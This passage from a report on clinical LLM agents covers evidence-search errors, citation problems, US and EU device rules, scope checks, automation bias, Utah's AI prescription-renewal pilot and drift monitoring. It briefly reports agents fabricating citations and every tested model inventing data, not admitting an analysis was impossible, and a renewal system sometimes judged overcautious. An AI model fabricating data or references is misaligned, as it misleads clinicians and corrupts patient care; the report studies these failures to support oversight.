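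A deeper problem is that the statistical model assumes the true risk ratio is the same in every trial. If that were so, favouring the pancreatic trial would only waste data. If the ratio differs between cancers, weighting by similarity makes sense, but the interval should also reflect how much the trials differ. The weights also depend on severity scores that an LLM chooses. Zhao and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different settings and asking experts to help set the penalties.

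### How errors compound in a search loop

Each search in an open loop builds on earlier results, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. If every step had an independent 95% chance of being right, a 10-step chain would have no errors about 60% of the time, and a 20-step chain about 36%.

Real agents can recover from some errors. In *ClinAgent*, Vaccarella, Cantini and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that answers questions from a trial registry and PubMed. Depending on the base model, only 39% to 56% of its tool calls worked the first time, but with retries, 85% to 97% of its actions succeeded. An agent can retry when a tool returns an error message. It gets no such warning when a search runs without error but returns the wrong studies, or when a summary leaves out something important. In the same test, the model variant with the best planning score got the lowest expert rating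 for factuality, 0.28 out of 1, against 0.65 for each of the others. The experts rated only four scenarios, so this is only weak evidence that a well-planned search can still end in a wrong answer.

Suppose an agent starts the IL-6 question with the CANTOS patients who reached low IL-6. One searching agent reports that they did better but omits that the comparison was not randomised. The main agent then looks for drugs that lower IL-6, finds the large effect on blood markers in RESCUE, and counts it as a second piece of evidence. The final report could badly overstate the evidence even if every sentence cited a real paper.

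DeepEvidence is exposed to this problem because it instructs its searching agents to summarize their main findings in one or two sentences. The full results stay in saved files, so the main agent can recover the missing detail only if it opens them. DeepER-Med screens the evidence for each sub-question before combining the answers, so it may catch a weak study early. When the researchers removed the sub-questions, its accuracy on a set of yes/no/maybe questions fell from 79.2% to 74.4%. They did not measure how often a mistake at one stage survived to the final report.

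### Fabricated and misleading citations

A language model that writes references from memory can cite papers that don't exist. DeepER-Med avoids this by fetching every reference from a database. Expert graders found fabricated citations in some of its rivals' answers. Google's AI Mode returned the most recent literature but had more references that nobody could trace.

Retrieving a reference from a database confirms that the paper exists, but the paper may still be irrelevant or retracted. Most of the 2025 oncology agent's faulty citations were irrelevant. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026) refers to reports that language models often cite retracted or unreliable studies. Software can check each reference against a list of retractions, but checking whether a paper supports a claim requires reading it.

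Relying on trusted databases can also delay an answer. DeepER-Med doesn't search the open web, so it would probably have missed the ZEUS result until the full paper appeared. Google's product could have found the company's announcement. A researcher might reasonably use both and verify what the web search finds.

Some agents invent data as well as references. *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* (Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which some tasks lacked the data needed to complete them. Every model tested made up data instead of reporting that the analysis was impossible.

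### What independent tests found about missed studies

Developers ran most of the tests described so far on their own systems. Gulluoglu and colleagues, from Northeastern University, AstraZeneca and elsewhere, instead tested commercial systems they had not developed. They asked the systems to use public data to find out why some patients with inflammatory diseases don't respond to treatment.

Kosmos, an autonomous research agent, worked for about eight hours and produced a polished report claiming several major discoveries. But it missed two highly relevant datasets, TAURUS and UNITI-2, and treated two nearly identical datasets from one research group as independent, so one appeared to confirm the other. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT-5.5 also missed TAURUS and UNITI-2. Neither model downloaded any data, and Claude clearly stated that it had only reviewed the literature and planned an analysis.

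The researchers then did the work themselves, using AI as a coding assistant. Their final data on treatment response came from four groups of patients, the two that Kosmos had missed and the two near-duplicates it had found. Kosmos had therefore found roughly one of the three independent sources.

The researchers' own predictions were only modestly better than the agents'. They scored 0.61 to 0.63 when predicting responses in a group of patients left out of the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kosmos scored 0.51 on the same prepared data, and Claude about 0.45. The human score may also be too high because it is an average over all four groups, and the near-duplicates could have helped to predict each other unless the researchers removed the overlap.

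Other outside tests found similar gaps. Gulluoglu and colleagues cite one in which the strongest models got 9.4% of multi-step literature searches right. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which deep-research products from Google, Perplexity and OpenAI each wrote a review of how the eye can reveal diseases elsewhere in the body. OpenAI's was the best, and readers without expertise could hardly tell it from a human's, which makes missing studies harder for them to notice. The same article reports that ordinary LLMs screening studies for radiology reviews rarely let irrelevant ones through but varied in how many relevant ones they caught.

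In *MedProbeBench*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 17 general models and research agents write reference chapters on 50 types of tumour. They compared the results with the World Health Organization's published chapters, broken into 5,133 separate claims. The best system scored 0.631 out of 1. Part of the score depends on the number of references, so a system can earn 40% of the search marks without finding any of the right references. The chapters focus more on describing and classifying tumours than on comparing treatments, so the test covers only some of what a translational question needs.

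One practical safeguard is to screen the rejected records again. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of AI for analysing deposits in the heart's arteries, used an agent to screen 1,415 titles, of which it rejected 1,280. A second session re-read all the rejected records and flagged 125 for a closer look, almost as many as the 135 that the first had chosen. A third session assessed those 125 without seeing the second's conclusions, and also checked a random 50 of the records rejected twice. Even if none of the 50 were relevant, up to about 6% of the 1,155 records rejected twice, or roughly 70 studies, could still be, by the rule of three. A larger sample would give a tighter limit.

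### Conflicts without weights

An agent that found every study would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. DeepEvidence's graph labels findings as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and keeps findings that conflict. For the IL-6 question, it might label CANTOS as support and CIRT and ZEUS as evidence against, although CIRT's drug never lowered IL-6. The labels don't show this, so the main agent has to work it out from the short notes attached to them.

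DeepER-Med's screening is meant to help, but the experts found answers that listed relevant studies without connecting them. In other cases, older, heavily cited studies had overshadowed newer ones. In an answer on how the kidneys control salt, for example, DeepER-Med presented an outdated account of a protein called GRK4 as current. That kind of error would be serious for IL-6, because other papers had been citing CANTOS for nine years when the ZEUS paper appeared.

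EligMeta weighs conflicting results only by how similar each trial's patients are to a target population. If Ruth's doctor chose a trial population with kidney disease as the target, ZEUS would sensibly count for more than CANTOS. But EligMeta's published rules don't compare drugs, so someone would still have to specify that canakinumab blocks a different signal, or leave CANTOS out of the pool.

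Open-ended agents have nevertheless produced useful leads. Gulluoglu and colleagues note that Google's Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs for a type of leukaemia, and another agent, Robin, proposed treatments for a common cause of blindness. Laboratory experiments supported candidates from both. Because experiments could separate the good ideas from the bad, the agents didn't have to weigh the evidence correctly every time. A company deciding whether to spend years on a trial like ZEUS has no such quick check, and a missed study or a misjudged conflict in the evidence would do it far more harm.

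## Setting the permitted scope and checking that an agent stays within it

Suppose the hospital that treats Ruth wants its doctors to use the metformin agent. Any published score comes from other patients and perhaps an older base model, so the hospital has to decide for itself which questions the agent may answer, then keep checking that it answers them well and doesn't answer any others. A regulator makes the same decision for a whole state or country.

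The work takes six steps. The limits below are plausible for the metformin agent, but a hospital should set its own before it sees any results, because a bad number is easy to excuse afterwards.

| Step | What to measure | What should stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Write the intended use | Whether staff agree on which of 20 sample requests the agent may answer | They disagree about several |
| Test on local past cases | Wrong answers, counted by type | A single "start" for a patient with an eGFR below 30 |
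| Run silently on new cases | The same errors, plus missing and late test results | Clearly more errors than on past cases |
| Go live with review | Overridden answers, and errors that reviewers miss | A serious harm, or reviewers who miss many planted errors |
| Monitor | Monthly error samples and shifts in the mix of answers | A shift that nobody can explain |
| Withdraw | Time needed to switch off and find affected patients | – |

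### Writing the intended use

The intended use statement lists the task, users and patients for which the maker has tested the product and offers it. For the metformin agent, it might read: "This agent helps the clinic's prescribers decide whether an adult with type 2 diabetes can start extended-release metformin. It is not for patients who are pregnant, on dialysis or in intensive care. It returns one of four answers with its sources and never places an order."

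Each phrase rules something out, and the hospital can test each one. The wording also matters legally, because the same software can fall under different rules when its users change. For example, US law would treat the metformin agent differently if the clinic put it on its website for patients.

### The US test for software that is not a medical device

Since 2016, US law has kept some decision-support software out of the definition of a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria.

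1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or a genetic sequence.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results, guidelines and drug labels.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

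The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. It replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, which had replaced one from 2022. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has softened its stance on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules on such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. The metformin agent benefits from this change because it gives one answer.

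The table applies the guidance to the agents described earlier. These are readings of the text, and the FDA has not ruled on them.

| Agent | Likely status in the US | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin agent, used by a doctor | Not a device | It reads a blood result and a label and shows both |
| AI Consult | Not a device | It comments on a clinician's notes, and the clinician decides |
| Triage agent that advises patients | Device | The exemption covers only software for professionals |
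| GPT-4 oncology agent | Device | It analyses scans and tissue slides |
| MIRA, if it treated real patients | Device | It orders tests and admits patients by itself |

Small changes in what software does can change how the FDA regulates it. Software can list the approved drugs for a lung cancer patient based on an FDA-authorised mutation test without being a medical device, but software that reads the raw sequencing data is a device. A program that estimates someone's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure and smoking can avoid enforcement, but one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours can't, because a doctor may not have time to check the reasoning.

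The FDA's examples of software that can stay outside the definition of a medical device include an alert that warns doctors against giving a non-selective beta-blocker to a patient with asthma. ATHENA-R1 made this mistake with carvedilol.

The FDA does not conduct a pre-sale review of products that fall outside the definition. Such a product may not have been tested by anyone else either, so the hospital's own tests may be the only independent ones.

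### The European rules

The EU has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs decisions about an individual's diagnosis or treatment is normally a device of at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Before a device in any of these classes can be sold, it needs an assessment by a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a government. The metformin agent would therefore need an outside assessment in Germany but probably not in Ohio. Some software from before May 2021 can stay on the market under the older rules until the end of 2028 if its makers do not change it significantly, but new LLM agents do not qualify.

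The EU's AI Act also classes two kinds of clinical AI as high-risk: medical devices that need assessment by a notified body, and systems for triaging emergency patients. Makers must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. Hospitals must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

The 2024 text of the Act applied the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to the separately listed systems and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states accepted the new dates in May 2026. If a hospital signs a contract now, the high-risk duties will probably begin during its term. Until then, the main requirements come from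 the device regulation.

### From past cases to live use

A test on local past cases should include many dangerous ones. Suppose the hospital picks 300 patients at random from those whose doctors considered metformin, and only 10 have an eGFR below 30. If the agent makes no mistakes on those 10, its true error rate on such patients could still be as high as 26%. If it made no mistakes on 300 such patients, that figure would be at most about 1%. The hospital should also count errors separately for groups such as older patients and those whose notes are in another language.

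The hospital should end the silent run, in which doctors don't see the agent's answers, after a set number of cases rather than a set time. HemaGuide's month-long silent run, for example, included too few cases to estimate the agreement rate precisely. When the agent and the doctor disagree, a third clinician should judge the two answers without knowing which is which.

A silent agent will sometimes correctly warn of a danger the doctor has missed. The hospital therefore needs someone, perhaps a pharmacist, who reads the most serious warnings every day and can step in.

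Once the agent is in use, a clinician approves each answer before anyone acts on it. In Google's clinic study of AMIE, a physician watched each chat live. Few hospitals could afford that for long, so most will have a clinician check only the finished answer.

### Requests outside the scope

Sooner or later, someone will ask the metformin agent a question that it was not built for.

| Request | Sign that it is out of scope | What the agent should do |
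|---|---|---|
| Metformin for a patient with a rare muscle disease | The diagnosis is not on the list of conditions the hospital tested | Refer to the doctor and name the diagnosis |
| "Could Ruth have ziltivekimab?" | The drug is not on the list, and the label lookup finds nothing | Decline, explain that the drug has no FDA label, and refer to a pharmacist |
| "Would blocking IL-6 prevent heart attacks?" | The question is not about one patient, and none of the four answers fits | Decline and pass it to a librarian or a research team |

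The hospital should not leave this decision to the language model alone. Before the model writes anything, ordinary software can compare the drug, the patient's age and each recorded diagnosis with fixed lists. The model can then sort the question by type, which helps when the wording is unusual, but it can make mistakes. A last check is whether the answer is one of the four allowed. If any check fails, the software sends the request and the facts already collected to a named person, so the patient does not have to start again.

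Rare diseases are the hardest case, because a list only works if someone has already recorded the diagnosis. A patient with an unrecognised rare disease looks like an ordinary patient with a few odd results. The agent can be told to refer anyone whose results do not fit together, but it will then also refer many people who don't have a rare disease.

There is little evidence that agents refuse well, and no published study seems to have tested a clinical agent on all three kinds of request. HemaGuide's developers have not systematically tested its warning about missing past cases, and the older GPT-4o models that checked cancer treatments rarely chose the "uncertain" label. GPT-5.5 did better in the simulated record system, but it acted in about one in 15 of the tasks that called for no action.

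A hospital can run its own test by mixing a few hundred out-of-scope requests with ordinary ones. It has to count both the out-of-scope requests the agent answered and the ordinary ones it refused, because an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first measure.

### Reviewers who trust the agent too much

Review protects patients only if the reviewer notices the agent's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, can make reviewers miss them. According to the FDA's guidance, this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt, and it gets worse when a decision is urgent.

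Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. They had deliberately made 12 of these ratings wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
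|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Long | 82% | 46% |

Long experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled X-rays. These were images rather than written advice, and a real product would hopefully make fewer errors. But rarer errors may be harder to catch, since a reviewer who has approved 200 good answers in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

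The confidence that ChatGPT Health and AMIE expressed was almost no guide to whether they were right, so a hospital should not display confidence figures as a reason to trust an answer. Showing the sources and any missing data is better. The reviewer can also record a decision before seeing the agent's, which takes time but shows what they would have decided alone.

A hospital can't tell from the override rate alone whether reviewers are checking the agent's answers. A 2% override rate could come from an excellent agent or from reviewers who click "approve" without reading. The hospital can find out by planting known errors among the answers and stopping them before they reach a patient. If reviewers catch 15 of 30 planted errors and the agent is wrong 4% of the time, about 2% of patients will get a wrong answer despite the review.

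Reviewers can also trust an agent too little, as the Kenyan clinical officers did when they ignored valid warnings from AI Consult. A hospital should therefore measure how often reviewers ignore good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began letting software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. State law reserves that job for licensed professionals, but Utah can suspend enforcement for a company that tests AI under agreed conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, limits the software to renewing drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

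#### Which drugs and which checks

The agreement listed 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and the state later removed one. Most are common drugs for long-term conditions, including metformin and lisinopril. The company left out all injections.

The list is still broader than "routine" suggests. It includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. It also doesn't specify whether each drug is a tablet, a cream or an eye drop. Ketorolac is listed for pain, but US labels limit the tablets to five days of use, so a 30-day renewal of them would always be wrong. The agreement limits renewals according to the accepted standard of care for each drug, which should prevent this. A hospital writing such a list should specify the form and maximum duration of each drug,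 so that ordinary software can enforce them.

The software checks a request in this order.

1. It confirms the patient's identity through an outside service.
2. It reads a photograph of the pill bottle or old label and matches the name to the patient.
3. It looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
4. It asks about the reason for the drug, how well it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests.
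5. It sends the renewal to the pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for one.

The fourth step depends heavily on the patient. If Ruth asked for more metformin, the software would ask whether her kidney tests were up to date, but the original agreement did not require it to access her eGFR result, which was 38. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists better record requirements among later improvements.

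Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI and clinicians chose the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases. The study did not test the intended use, which is deciding whether someone can safely stay on a drug.

#### The first results

In Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription refills, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review the decisions after the renewals are sent, and later they review a sample of 5–10% each month. Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the percentages.

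| Of every 100 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal, and the physician agreed | 66 |
| Software recommended renewal, but the physician wanted more information | 6 |
| Software referred the case, and the physician agreed | 19 |
| Software referred the case, and the physician thought it overcautious | 9 |

The software referred 19 of the 25 cases that a physician thought needed a closer look. It failed to refer the other six, and it also referred some cases that did not need it. This is some of the best evidence from live use on whether an agent hands over cases when it should.

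The headline figures were more favourable. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed only the rest, so the second review could raise this figure but not lower it. The figure rose to 97% when a renewal counted as appropriate if either physician approved it. Both physicians worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case from the facts the software had collected, so they would not have known about a new symptom if the software had failed to ask about it. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

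After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found that the system was vulnerable to deliberate misuse. By the rule of three, even if none of 250 patients suffered a serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, and a bad prescription renewal may take months to cause harm.

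The Doctronic agreement uses how often the software and physicians agree as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. In a later Utah pilot, Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric drugs, has to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both have failed the first test, although the two pilots may count agreement differently. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass that test by luck about one time in eight.

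#### Who decides, and how the scope grows

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was made, and in April it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and later set up a joint working group with the board. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the overseers at the time were five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. News From The States reports the state's reply that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch.

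Utah's waiver covers only state law. The FDA's guidance treats software that advises patients as a device, and the agency told the Associated Press (2026) that it had not authorised any AI chatbots. It has also signalled that it does not plan to intervene, so the pilot depends on both Utah's permission and the FDA's inaction.

In August, the pilot was still in its first phase. In October, Utah approved three more pilots, one of which lets software from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The new pilots could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had warned of this kind of growth, which she calls scope creep. Giving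 each new pilot its own agreement is the right way to widen the scope, but the state approved initial prescriptions before its oldest pilot had completed the phase in which physicians check everything.

### Monitoring, and switching the agent off

An agent that passed every test can still get worse, which engineers call drift. The hospital may change how it records blood results, the label may change, or the supplier may replace the base model. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* rated 49 studies of healthcare agents published between October 2023 and June 2025 and found that all but one had no working way to detect and correct drift. Many of these were research prototypes that never reached a clinic, and the reviewers gave no credit for features that a paper mentioned without a concrete procedure. Still, a hospital that buys an agent should assume that it will have to build the monitoring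 itself.

Reading a small sample of cases is not enough to reliably catch a rise in errors. Suppose the metformin agent answers 400 requests a month and its error rate rises from 1% to 3%. A 5% sample contains 20 cases and has a 46% chance of including at least one error. A 10% sample has a 70% chance, but it would have a 33% chance even if the error rate had stayed at 1%.

Counting all 400 answers is more sensitive. If the agent normally answers "start" for 72% of patients and the figure rises to 80%, the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. The cause may be harmless, such as a new group of younger patients, but staff should check. The hospital can also rerun the same 100 test cases every week, which would reveal a change in the base model within days. Neither method shows what happened to the patients, so staff still need to follow up a sample of them and record complaints.

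The hospital should decide in advance who can switch the agent off, and that person should not need the supplier's consent. Utah's agreement lets the state end the Doctronic pilot at any time and for any reason. Doctors and pharmacists also need to stay practised at working without the agent, or the hospital will hesitate to stop it once everyone depends on it.

Switching the agent off does not undo its earlier answers. A patient whose prescription was wrongly renewed for 90 days may keep taking the drug for three months. The hospital therefore needs a log of every answer, and the version of the agent that gave it, to identify which patients to call.
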